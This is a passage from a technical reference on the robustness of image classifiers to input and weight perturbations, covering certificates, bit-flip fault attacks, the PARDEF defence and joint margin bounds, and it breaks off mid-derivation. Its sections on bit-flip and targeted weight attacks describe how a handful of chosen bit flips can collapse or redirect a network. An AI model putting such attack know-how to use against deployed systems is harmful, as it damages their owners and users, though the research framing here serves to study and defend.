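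RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on the models it lists. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary networks to measure how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and input budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost, in points |
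|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary network that has the same architecture or, in about half the cases, a closely related one. RobustBench also records each model's architecture and year, and whether its training used extra data. None of these entries concerns changes to the weights.

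The best CIFAR-10 model under the $\ell_\infty$ budget in Bunzel's snapshot classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The snapshot's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so newer models may do better. Further gains seem to require much more computation. Brau and colleagues describe a model that reached 74% on attacked images after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Its developers fitted a scaling law to their results and estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

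Recent defence papers use the same kind of evaluation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under attacks that change only the image: a single gradient step, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, an older optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack.

### Certificates that rely on fixed weights

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a certifiable one. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the class with the most votes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two leading classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of winning a vote, the prediction is safe within an $\ell_2$ distance of

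$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the distance is 0.64. Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so the certificate comes from a sample of votes and holds only with a chosen level of confidence. More confidence requires more votes. Every vote uses the same weights.

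Lipschitz-bounded networks give a certificate without sampling, because their designers build each layer so that it can't enlarge a change in its input. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1, and the certified distance is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Most such networks had at most 32 million parameters until *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion. Its training method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some features to neighbouring positions. On ImageNet, the larger networks improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-bounded models. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates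 at comparable distances.

A certificate of this kind applies only to one particular set of weights. For example, if a layer's weight matrix is the 1,000 × 1,000 identity, which is orthogonal, raising every entry by 0.001 makes the layer stretch some input changes by a factor of 2. The same margin then guarantees only half the distance. The original certificate does not cover the altered network, but recomputing it for the new weights gives the correct, smaller distance.

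Certificates can be wrong even without tampering, because the theorems behind them assume exact numbers and the software that issues them uses rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in the code of one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance. Separately, the common numerical method for estimating a layer's stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the factor and makes the certified radius too large.

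### Weight perturbations, with clean inputs

Liu and colleagues published a fault-injection attack on neural networks in 2017. One version changed a single bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum, to change the class the network predicted. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) argue that such early attacks were too easy because they targeted floating-point weights. A floating-point number contains an exponent, and flipping the exponent's highest bit can make a weight enormous. In their simulation, one such flip in a randomly chosen weight ruined ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million weights.

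They therefore attacked networks with 8-bit weights, where flipping a bit cannot take a weight outside the representable range. They choose the flips one at a time, using gradients to estimate which would raise the loss most. They assume the attacker can read all the weights and has a few hundred sample images, but no training data or correct labels. The input images are unperturbed.

ResNet-18 classifies 69.8% of ImageNet test images correctly at full precision and 69.5% with 8-bit weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of about 93 million reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chosen changes to the inputs also reduce accuracy much more than random ones.

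The 13 flips are the median of five runs and an upper bound on the number needed. The search fixes each flip before looking for the next, so a better search might find a smaller set. ResNet-50 needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older and larger network, needed 17. On CIFAR-10, individual runs across several networks and bit widths needed between 6 and 50. In VGG16, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet, 20 flips confined to the first layer reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10%, while 20 confined to the last layer left it at 84.6%. An error in the first layer can grow as it passes through the later layers.

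The attack reduces accuracy only to chance, while PGD on inputs can reduce it to zero. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to the need to use one altered network for every image. That explains what happens in practice well, but altered weights can in principle push accuracy below chance. If the output labels were rotated, so that every "hen" became a "goose", every "goose" a "duck" and so on, the network would get almost everything wrong. This would require rewriting the last layer, which takes far more than 13 bit flips.

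They also tried to adapt the min-max defence to bit flips by training the network on both its ordinary loss and its loss after one harmful flip per batch. This didn't improve robustness. There are roughly $10^{94}$ ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so it's not surprising that training on individual flips left other combinations available. Coarser quantisation didn't reliably help either, since attacks on networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights needed similar numbers of flips.

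A network that guesses at random is easy to notice, so *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) looks at weight changes with a narrower effect. It defines three goals: making the network assign every input to one chosen class, making it assign one class to another regardless of side effects, and doing the same while the remaining classes keep their correct predictions. In the main ImageNet example, flipping 27 of ResNet-18's 88 million bits made the network classify every hen as a goose, and accuracy on the other images was 59.35%. If the network started near the 69.5% of the earlier experiment, it lost about ten points, which an owner would notice in a routine test. The attacker may not change the input, so attacks that need a trigger are excluded.

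### How far a weight change can reduce the margin

Attacks show that a harmful weight change exists, whereas a certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same for every weight change within a budget. Weng and colleagues developed such a certificate in 2020. It can be used in training, but Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this requires an extra optimisation routine and more computation. They derived a simpler formula in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, a separate paper from the group's work on joint perturbations.

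Suppose every weight in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network can move by up to $\varepsilon_w$. The margin of the correct class $y$ over a rival $i$ can then fall by at most

$$\Delta_N=\varepsilon_w\,\|w_y-w_i\|_1\,\|z^{N-1}\|_1\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}\|W^k\|_{\text{row}}.$$

Here $z^{N-1}$ is what layer $N$ receives from the layer before it, and its $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of its entries' absolute values. The vectors $w_y$ and $w_i$ are the last-layer weights for the two classes. The norm $\|W^k\|_{\text{row}}$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of layer $k$, so it limits how much that layer can enlarge an error. The formula covers every layer except the last, which has a simpler bound of $2\varepsilon_w\|z^{L-1}\|_1$.

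For example, the small network from the background section has input $(1,\,0.5)$, whose absolute values sum to 1.5. The last-layer weights for A and B are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their difference has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2. With a budget of 0.1 in the first layer only, the bound is $0.1\times2\times1.5=0.3$. The bound is exact here because the worst weight changes lower $h_1$ by 0.15 and raise $h_2$ by 0.15, for a total of 0.3.

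If both layers can change, the method adds their contributions. It calculates the last layer's contribution from the largest hidden values that the first layer could produce, 1.65 and 0.65, which gives $2\times0.1\times2.3=0.46$. The total is 0.76, while the true worst-case reduction is 0.70. The bound is 0.06 too high because it uses the lowest value of $h_1$ in one step and the highest in the next. It still proves that the margin stays at or above 0.24.

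The input appears in this calculation only through the fixed number 1.5. The bound also loosens with depth because it multiplies the layers' row sums. Five intermediate layers with row sums of 4 would multiply an early error by 1,024 in the bound, even if no weight change within the budget could have nearly that effect. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that their training method can therefore handle only small weight budgets.

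They also ask whether robustness to weight changes carries over from the training examples to new ones. For a network in which one layer can change, their theorem bounds the error on new data under the worst weight change. The bound is the share of training examples without a sufficient safety margin, plus terms for the complexity of the network. One of those terms grows with $\varepsilon_w$ and with the product of the layers' norms, which is a reason to keep the norms small during training. They call their bounds non-vacuous because the bounds fell as the training set grew. But a bound on an error rate is informative only when it is below 1, and a bound could fall and still be above 1.

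### Training against the worst weights

Tsai and colleagues regard the min-max problem over weights as awkward because training and the attacker change the same weights, so one step might seem to undo the other. A small example shows that the steps don't cancel if training sets the central weights and the attacker sets a displacement from them.

A network with a single weight $\theta$ could have a loss with two valleys, $100\,\theta^2$ near $\theta=0$ and $0.1+(\theta-5)^2$ near $\theta=5$. Ordinary training favors the first valley because its lowest loss is zero. If an attacker can then move the weight by 0.1, the loss rises to 1 from the bottom of the first valley but only to 0.11 from the bottom of the second. Training against the worst such displacement would therefore favor the second valley.

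Finding the worst displacement in a real network is much harder, and PGD may miss it. Tsai and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the inner maximum with their margin bound. The bound depends only on the centre and the data, so the problem becomes an ordinary minimisation. In the small network, training would adjust the weights to widen the gap between the margin of 1 and the possible reduction of 0.76.

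A loss built from the bound overestimates the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training lowers an underestimate of it. Lowering an overestimate is safe because the true worst-case loss can't exceed it. But in a deep network the overestimate may be so far above the true value that training reduces accuracy to prevent changes that can't occur.

The loss in their experiments is a compromise:

$$\ell^*=\ell_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\eta+\mu\sum_{k=1}^{L}\text{(norms of layer }k).$$

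Here $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\eta$ is the bound on the margin reduction. Their best model used $\lambda=0.0125$ and $\mu=0.045$. Because the bound is only a lightly weighted penalty, the total training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not certify that the worst-case loss is low.

They tested the method mainly on a four-layer MNIST network, using PGD with 200 steps on the weights. Across a range of weight budgets, the area under the accuracy curve was about twice that of an ordinary network. The new loss also reduced the accuracy lost to 2-bit quantisation by a factor of three. Plain adversarial training with PGD on the weights was ineffective, which is consistent with Rakin and colleagues' failure with bit flips. Both results concern particular training recipes, so neither proves that the min-max approach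 must fail for weights.

### Protecting the stored weights

Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, present a defence called PARDEF, which needs no retraining. It has three parts:

- Before deployment, it uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the network's internal channels without changing the function they compute. The attacker then has more trouble finding sensitive weights.
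- It stores the weights as 8-bit numbers with an error-correcting code, which repairs some changes when the model loads and detects most of the others.
- During use, it adds small random noise to the weights, runs the network several times and averages the results. If the prediction looks uncertain, it runs more copies and takes a vote.

The third part resembles randomised smoothing with the noise moved from the input to the weights, but it doesn't come with a certificate.

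PARDEF assumes that the attacker changes the model file before loading and can't read the key, which is stored in protected hardware. It doesn't cover changes to memory after loading. Duan and colleagues tested two networks on three image datasets, where the defence reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 points. The table gives the range of attack success across the six combinations, measured as the share of initially correct predictions that the attack changes.

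| Weight change | No defence | PARDEF, attack aimed at one part of it | PARDEF, attack aimed at several parts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 bit flips | 71–85% | 34–41% | 42–50% |
| Coordinated changes to 5 channels | 80–93% | 40–61% | 49–70% |
| Small changes to many weights | 20–59% | 5–19% | 10–24% |

Duan and colleagues call the strongest attacks "joint" because these attacks target several parts of the defence at once. All of them leave the input images unperturbed.

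The defence helps, but an attacker who knows about it can still overturn about half the correct predictions in many of these cases. Duan and colleagues report that it typically reduces attack success by 40–70%, but some reductions are smaller. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, for example, small changes to many weights succeed on 25.7% of images without the defence, 19.3% with it, and 24.4% under the strongest attack. The bit-flip figures are hard to interpret because PARDEF is supposed to refuse to load a model when it detects an error that it can't repair. About a third of the damaged blocks in a 50-flip test had such errors, so an attack would usually stop the model from loading. The success rates therefore seem to describe a model that loads anyway.

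### How the two threat models differ

The two kinds of attack also differ in the ways shown in the table. The sizes are for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with the usual 224 × 224 pixel images.

| | Input perturbation | Weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The weights | The inputs |
| Numbers open to change | 150,528 pixel values | 11.7 million weights, or 93.5 million stored bits |
| Usual budget | A small change to every pixel value | A few bit flips, changes to a few channels, or a small change to every weight |
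| Reach of one change | Usually one input | Every input the altered network processes |
| Access | The ability to submit inputs; some attacks need only the network's answers | The ability to alter weights, usually with full knowledge of them |
| Visible damage | None on ordinary inputs | From errors in one class to complete collapse |
| Usual measure of success | Accuracy at a fixed budget | Flips needed for a fixed drop in accuracy, or the share of correct predictions overturned |

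Input and weight attacks are hard to compare directly because their success is measured differently. RobustBench limits the size of the perturbation and reports the accuracy that remains, whereas *Bit-Flip Attack* sets a target accuracy and reports the number of bit flips needed to reach it. A robust accuracy of 75% and a count of 13 flips can't be put on a common scale, and converting either into the other's form would require new attacks.

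The larger number of weights doesn't by itself make weight attacks easier. An attacker who can change every weight slightly has about 78 times as many numbers to adjust as one who can change every pixel value. But an attacker limited to 13 bit flips can change at most 13 weights, and the difficulty is finding the right ones.

An input attacker usually has to compute a new perturbation for each image and feed it to the network. A weight attacker needs a much rarer kind of access, but only once. After that, ordinary users' inputs trigger the errors.

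The defences differ because a trained weight has a correct value that its owner can record. Error-correcting codes and signed fingerprints check the stored weights against that record, and the owner can restore the original file if they don't match. A new photograph has no such record, so defences against input perturbations have to either make the network tolerate the change or flag it as suspicious from the image alone.

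## Theory: how far a joint perturbation can move the output

The weight-only bound in the previous section assumes a fixed input. If the input can change too, the altered weights multiply different values, and the input change passes through altered weights. In their paper on joint perturbations, Tsai and colleagues bound how far the margin can fall when both the input and the weights change. They start with the case where only one layer's weights can change.

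### One perturbed layer and a perturbed input

Suppose each weight in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network can move by up to $\varepsilon_N$ and each input coordinate by up to $\varepsilon_x$. Write $m_\theta(x)$ for the margin of the correct class $y$ over a rival $i$. The proof splits the fall in the margin into two parts:

$$m_\theta(x)-m_{\theta'}(x')=\underbrace{m_\theta(x)-m_{\theta'}(x)}_{\text{weight part}}+\underbrace{m_{\theta'}(x)-m_{\theta'}(x')}_{\text{input part}}.$$

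The weight part keeps the original input, so the weight-only bound $\Delta_N$ covers it. The input part compares two inputs in a network whose weights have already changed. If layer $N$ isn't the last layer, the proof bounds the input part by working backwards from the scores:

1. The margin is the dot product of $w_y-w_i$ with the last hidden values. By Hölder's inequality, it can change by at most $\|w_y-w_i\|_1$ times the largest change in any of those values.
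2. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never widens the gap between two numbers. The proof can therefore ignore it.
3. An unaltered layer $k$ multiplies the largest change by at most $\|W^k\|_{\text{row}}$, its largest row sum of absolute weights.
4. In layer $N$, each unit has $d_N$ incoming weights and each weight can grow by $\varepsilon_N$, so the row sum can reach $\|W^N\|_{\text{row}}+d_N\varepsilon_N$.
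5. At the input, the largest change is $\varepsilon_x$.

Multiplying these factors and adding the weight part gives Theorem 1. The margin can fall by at most

$$\|w_y-w_i\|_1\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}\|W^k\|_{\text{row}}\left[\varepsilon_N\|z^{N-1}\|_1+\varepsilon_x\prod_{m=1}^{N-1}\|W^m\|_{\text{row}}\big(\|W^N\|_{\text{row}}+d_N\varepsilon_N\big)\right].$$

Separate bounds for input and weight changes would miss the cross term, which is the part that contains $\varepsilon_x\varepsilon_Nd_N$. The ratio of the cross term to the input-only term is $d_N\varepsilon_N/\|W^N\|_{\text{row}}$, or the weight budget divided by the average absolute weight in the layer's heaviest row. The cross term is therefore minor if the budget is 1% of that average, and as large as the input-only term if the budget equals it.

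In the small network from the background section, the input is $(1,\,0.5)$, the first layer's row sums are 3 and 4, and each unit has two incoming weights. With both budgets at 0.1 and only the first layer open to change, the bound is

$$2\times\big[0.1\times1.5+0.1\times(4+2\times0.1)\big]=1.14.$$

The bound allows the margin to fall by 1.14, with 0.30 from the weights, 0.80 from the input and 0.04 from the cross term. The margin starts at 1.0, so the bound can't rule out an error. The true worst case is a fall of exactly 1.0, which leaves the two scores tied. The bound is larger mostly because it uses a row sum of 4 for both hidden units, although one of them has a row sum of 3. When the input and weight budgets are equal, the bound guarantees a correct prediction for budgets up to about 0.088, while the true limit is 0.1.

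The true cross term is zero here because the harmful input change lowers one coordinate and raises the other by the same amount. In the 10-dimensional classifier from the section on definitions, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the fall, of which 0.9 is the cross term. The true fall is 1.32.

If the altered layer is the last one, the proof moves the input first and then changes the weights at the new input. The bound becomes

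$$\varepsilon_x\|w_y-w_i\|_1\prod_{m=1}^{L-1}\|W^m\|_{\text{row}}+2\varepsilon_L\prod_{m=1}^{L-1}\|W^m\|_{\text{col}}\,\big(\|x\|_1+d_0\varepsilon_x\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{\text{col}}$ is the largest column sum of absolute weights and $d_0$ is the number of input coordinates. On the small network with budgets of 0.1, this gives 2.16, almost twice the true fall of 1.12. The product of column sums allows the hidden values to add up to 6.8, but no input within the budget takes their sum above 2.3.

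This version also needs an activation function that outputs zero at zero. ReLU does, but the sigmoid, which the paper lists as covered, outputs 0.5. With an input of zero and no input budget, the formula gives zero even though the last layer's weights multiply hidden values of 0.5.

### All layers perturbed

Theorem 2 lets every layer $m$ change within its own budget $\varepsilon_m$. The margin can then fall by at most $\tau+\zeta$, where

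$$\tau=\varepsilon_x\big(\|w_y-w_i\|_1+2d_L\varepsilon_L\big)\prod_{m=1}^{L-1}\big(\|W^m\|_{\text{row}}+d_m\varepsilon_m\big),$$

$$\zeta=\|w_y-w_i\|_1\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\varepsilon_k\,\|h^{(k-1)*}\|_1\prod_{m=k+1}^{L-1}\|W^m\|_{\text{row}}+2\varepsilon_L\|h^{(L-1)*}\|_1.$$

Here $h^{0*}$ is the original input, and $h^{k*}$ is meant to be the largest set of values that layer $k$ can output when the weights change. The term $\zeta$ bounds the damage from weight changes at the original input. It has one contribution per layer, which the later layers enlarge. Tsai and colleagues describe $\tau$ as the error that an input perturbation causes when the weights are also perturbed. To get $\tau$, they multiply the input budget by the largest norm that each altered layer can reach.

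For the small network with all budgets at 0.1, $\zeta=0.76$, as in the previous section, and $\tau=0.1\times2.4\times4.2\approx1.01$. Their sum is 1.77, and the true worst fall is 1.42. With the weight budgets at zero, $\tau$ would be 0.80, so cross terms account for about 0.21 of the 1.01.

The paper says that each term alone corresponds to one-sided sensitivity. This is true of $\zeta$, which doesn't contain $\varepsilon_x$, but $\tau$ contains every budget and all the cross terms.

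### An error in the all-layer bound

In the theorem, $h^{k*}$ comes from raising every weight by its full budget, except that in the first layer each weight moves in the direction of its input's sign. Tsai and colleagues explain in the weight-only paper that hidden values are never negative, so raising a weight can never lower the value it feeds into.

That is true if the layer's inputs stay fixed. But the same procedure also raises those inputs, and a larger input multiplied by a negative weight lowers the next unit's value. The first hidden layer is unaffected because its input doesn't change, so the two-layer calculations above are sound. From the second hidden layer on, $h^{k*}$ can be too small.

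The counterexample below comes from a check done for this reference, not from a published result. The network's input is 1. Its first hidden layer has two units with weights $(1,1)$, its second has one unit with incoming weights $(-1,1)$, and its two output scores have weights $(0,0)$. The perturbation budgets are 0.5 for the first layer, 0 for the second, 0.1 for the last and 0 for the input. Before any perturbation, both scores are 0.

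| | Choice in the theorem | A worse choice within the same budgets |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-layer weights | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| First hidden values | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Second hidden value | ReLU(−1.5 + 1.5) = 0 | ReLU(−0.5 + 1.5) = 1 |
| Last-layer weights | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| First score minus second | 0 | 0.2 |

The formula gives the same answer as the middle column. Since $\varepsilon_x=0$, $\tau$ is zero. The last-layer weights are equal, so the sum in $\zeta$ is zero, and the remaining term is $2\times0.1\times0=0$. The theorem therefore implies that the first score can't exceed the second, but in fact it can exceed it by 0.2.

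The error can also produce a false certificate for a network with a comfortable margin, not just for a tie between two scores with zero weights. Let the first hidden layer have three units $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equal to 1 at the input 1. In the second hidden layer, five units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5b-0.5a)$ and a sixth copies $c$. Class A's score is the sixth value and class B's score is 0, so the margin is 1. With the same budgets as before, the formula limits the fall in the margin to $0.5+0.3=0.8$, which would guarantee a margin of at least 0.2. But an attacker can set $a=0.5$, $b=1.5$ and $c=0.5$, which makes all six second-layer values 0.5. Lowering each of A's last-layer weights by 0.1 and raising each of B's by 0.1 then gives scores of 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, so the prediction is wrong.

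The same definition appears in the preprint, the workshop version and the weight-only paper's theorem for all layers. Tsai and colleagues also published the joint paper at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in June 2021, and that version may differ. Neither Theorem 1 nor $\tau$ uses the definition.

Two replacements make $\zeta$ a valid bound for ReLU networks. One uses products of norms, as the last-layer case of Theorem 1 does. It replaces $\|h^{k*}\|_1$ with a number $H_k$ that starts at $H_0=\|x\|_1$ and grows by

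$$H_k=\big(\|W^k\|_{\text{col}}+n_k\varepsilon_k\big)H_{k-1},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of units in layer $k$. In the three-layer counterexample, this gives $H_2=3$ and a bound of 0.6, which is valid but three times the true value.

The other replacement is an interval, with a lower and an upper limit, for each hidden value. In the counterexample, both first-layer values are between 0.5 and 1.5, so the second-layer value is between 0 and 1. The bound is then $2\times0.1\times1=0.2$, which is exact. In the larger example, intervals give a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin, while the true worst case is −0.1. Intervals are the better choice in both examples because they account for each weight's sign.

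### The regulariser

Tsai and colleagues turn Theorem 2 into a training loss by adding its two terms as penalties:

$$\ell'=\ell_{\text{cls}}+\alpha\max_{i\ne y}\tau+\beta\max_{i\ne y}\zeta.$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{cls}}$ can be cross-entropy on either the original inputs or adversarial inputs found by PGD. For a given pair of classes, $\tau$ is the same for every training example, so its penalty only reduces the weights' absolute sums. The penalty on $\zeta$ also depends on how strongly each example activates the network.

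As in the weight-only loss, the penalties have small coefficients (the nonzero ones were between 0.0003 and 0.25), so a low training loss would not be a certificate even if the theorem were correct.

The regulariser can still work as a heuristic, and it improved measured robustness in the group's experiments. Smaller weights and hidden values usually make a network less sensitive, whether or not the formula is a true bound. The error could matter if training reduced $h^{k*}$ through cancellation, which would lower the penalty without making the network safer. In the three-layer counterexample, the penalty is zero even though the network is vulnerable. I expect this effect to be small at small weight budgets, where $h^{k*}$ is close to the ordinary hidden values, but an interval version of the penalty would remove the problem.

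### Why the bounds grow with depth

Like the weight-only bound, both theorems multiply one row sum per layer. A perturbation reaches the bound only if, at every layer, the signs of the incoming change align with the row that has the largest absolute sum and ReLU passes the whole change. Tsai and colleagues list some conditions under which their weight-only bound is exact, such as positive last-layer weights and equal absolute row sums in the hidden layer, but a trained network is unlikely to meet them.

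A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The group's test network for MNIST takes 784 pixel values and has layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. Suppose its weights still have the usual random starting values for ReLU networks, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$ for a unit with $n$ inputs. The absolute values in a typical row then sum to about $1.13\sqrt n$. Multiplying typical row sums through the network gives about 33,000, so the bound allows a change of 0.01 in every pixel to move the margin by 330. The absolute values in the actual gradient at a typical input sum to only about 45, so the same change would move the margin by about 0.45 if the network were linear.

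The difference arises because terms with random signs mostly cancel in the network, and the bound doesn't account for this cancellation. Each extra layer of 64 units multiplies the bound by about 9 but leaves the typical gradient about the same size. Ten such layers would make the bound more than a billion times larger. Training changes the weights, so these figures don't describe a trained network, but the bound would still omit any cancellation there.

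Weight budgets increase this growth because each altered layer contributes a larger factor to $\tau$. In the same randomly initialised network, a weight budget of 0.01 raises $\tau$ by about 57% compared with input changes alone. At most half of that increase comes from the first layer, where each unit has 784 incoming weights.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* calls the group's weight-only theorems "pessimistic" and derives an exact answer for changes to one layer at a fixed input. If the part of the network after that layer is locally invertible, the smallest harmful weight change has the Euclidean size

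$$\frac{\|v\|_2}{\|z^{N-1}\|_2},$$

where $v$ is the smallest change in the layer's output that would produce the wrong prediction. In the first layer of the small network, that comes to $0.707/1.118\approx0.63$.

Evaluating the paper's formula at the worst input gives the exact joint answer for this network, although the paper itself doesn't perturb the input. At $(0.9,\,0.6)$ the margin is 0.3, and the smallest weight change that produces a tie is about 0.20. An input change of 0.1 per coordinate therefore cuts the weight change an attacker needs by more than two thirds. The worst input is much harder to find in a deep network, and the formula has no closed-form counterpart for changes to several layers.

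### Generalisation bounds that perturb the weights

Research on adversarially robust generalization also has to bound joint perturbations. Adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training examples than on new ones, and the gap in robust accuracy can reach 50% on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bound this gap with a proof that adds random noise to the weights while the inputs are adversarially perturbed.

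PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the average error of a network with noisy weights. The bound is tighter when the distribution of noisy weights is close to a prior, which is a distribution chosen without using the training data. More noise generally brings the two distributions closer. The bound carries over to the network without noise only if the noise rarely changes a prediction, so the proof has to show how much noise can be added before predictions change more often.

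For adversarial inputs, the relevant quantity is the robust margin, the smallest margin that any allowed input change can produce. Let $R_0$ be the share of new examples with a robust margin of zero or less, and let $\hat R_\gamma$ be the share of training examples with a robust margin of at most $\gamma$. Suppose that with probability at least one half, random noise $u$ changes every robust margin between two classes by less than $\gamma/2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

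$$R_0\le\hat R_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}},$$

where $P$ is the prior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

Changing the weights also changes which input is worst, so directly comparing the network's outputs before and after the noise involves two different inputs as well as two sets of weights. Xiao and colleagues think there may be no reasonable general bound on the difference between these outputs without extra assumptions. Farnia and colleagues had earlier assumed that the size of the loss gradient is always at least some $\kappa$ near the data. Their bound goes to infinity as $\kappa$ goes to zero, and it covers particular attack algorithms rather than every input in the ball.

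Comparing margins instead of full outputs avoids the problem. Suppose the robust margin is higher with weights $w$ than with $w'$, and let $x'$ be the worst input for $w'$. The robust margin of $w$ is its minimum margin over the ball, so it is at most the margin of $w$ at $x'$. The difference between the two robust margins is therefore at most the difference between the two networks' margins at $x'$. A weight-only bound that holds at every input in the ball is enough to bound this difference.

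If the noise $U_k$ in each of the $L$ layers has a spectral norm of at most $1/L$ of that layer's own, this argument bounds the change in the robust margin by

$$2e\,(B+\varepsilon_x)\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W^k\|_2\;\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_k\|_2}{\|W^k\|_2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) and $B$ is the largest Euclidean length of an input. The constant $e$ appears because a growth of $1/L$ in each of $L$ layers multiplies their product by at most $e$. The cross term is the part with $\varepsilon_x$ times the weight noise. It has no explicit factor for the number of inputs per unit, since Euclidean budgets don't let every coordinate change by the full amount.

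The resulting generalisation bound is Neyshabur and colleagues' earlier bound for unperturbed inputs, with $B$ replaced by $B+\varepsilon_x$. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1, $B$ can be as large as 55, so an input budget of 0.5 barely changes it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from how those bounds were derived and don't explain the large gap seen in practice. They suggest that the weights are a more likely reason, because adversarial training produced larger norm products in their experiments. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, because their bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed $10^9$ and an error rate can't exceed 1.

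Later papers apply the same approach to other problems. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) bounds the norm of the confusion matrix, which records how often a network mistakes each class for each of the others, under adversarial inputs. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how much weight changes can affect the robust margin when the inputs are graphs. *S2O* (2026) applies these bounds to adversarial training and notes that $B+\varepsilon_x$ is hard to optimise because it reflects the size of the adversarial examples.

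None of these bounds certifies a network whose weights change after training. The noise is a device in the proof, and the error rate on the left side is for the original weights. The step that compares margins at a single input is useful for joint robustness, though, because it turns a weight-only bound into a joint one:

$$\min_{x',\,\theta'}m_{\theta'}(x')\;\ge\;\min_{x'}m_\theta(x')-\max_{x'}\Delta(x'),$$

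where $\Delta(x')$ bounds the fall in the margin when only the weights change at input $x'$. For the small network with budgets of 0.1 on the input and the first layer, the worst margin under input changes alone is 0.3. The weight-only bound is 0.2 times the sum of the input's entries, which is at most 1.7 within the input budget. The joint margin is therefore at least $0.3-0.34=-0.04$. This is closer to the true value of 0 than the −0.14 from Theorem 1, because it starts from the exact result for input changes. For a large network, somebody would first have to compute that result or a good lower bound on it.

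## Theory: verifying a network when inputs and weights are both uncertain

The margin formulas in the previous section take little time to compute, but they can fail to certify networks that are robust. Exact verifiers, which always give the right answer, exist for input perturbations but can be very slow. Letting the weights vary as well requires a different kind of mathematics, because the network then multiplies one unknown by another.

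### Products of unknowns

With fixed weights, a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active. In the small network from the background section, both hidden units are active for every input within 0.1 of $(1,\,0.5)$, so the margin is $3x_1-4x_2$ throughout that square. Finding the lowest margin in the square is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently even with many thousands of variables.

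A network with $k$ ReLU units can have up to $2^k$ activation patterns, and exact verification is hard because it has to search through them. A mixed-integer linear program uses one binary variable per unit to record whether that unit is active, and everything else stays linear.

Now let the weights vary too. Write $w_{ij}$ for the first-layer weights, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ for how much more $h_1$ and $h_2$ contribute to the score for A than to the score for B. With both hidden units active, the margin is

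$$u_1(w_{11}x_1+w_{12}x_2)+u_2(w_{21}x_1+w_{22}x_2).$$

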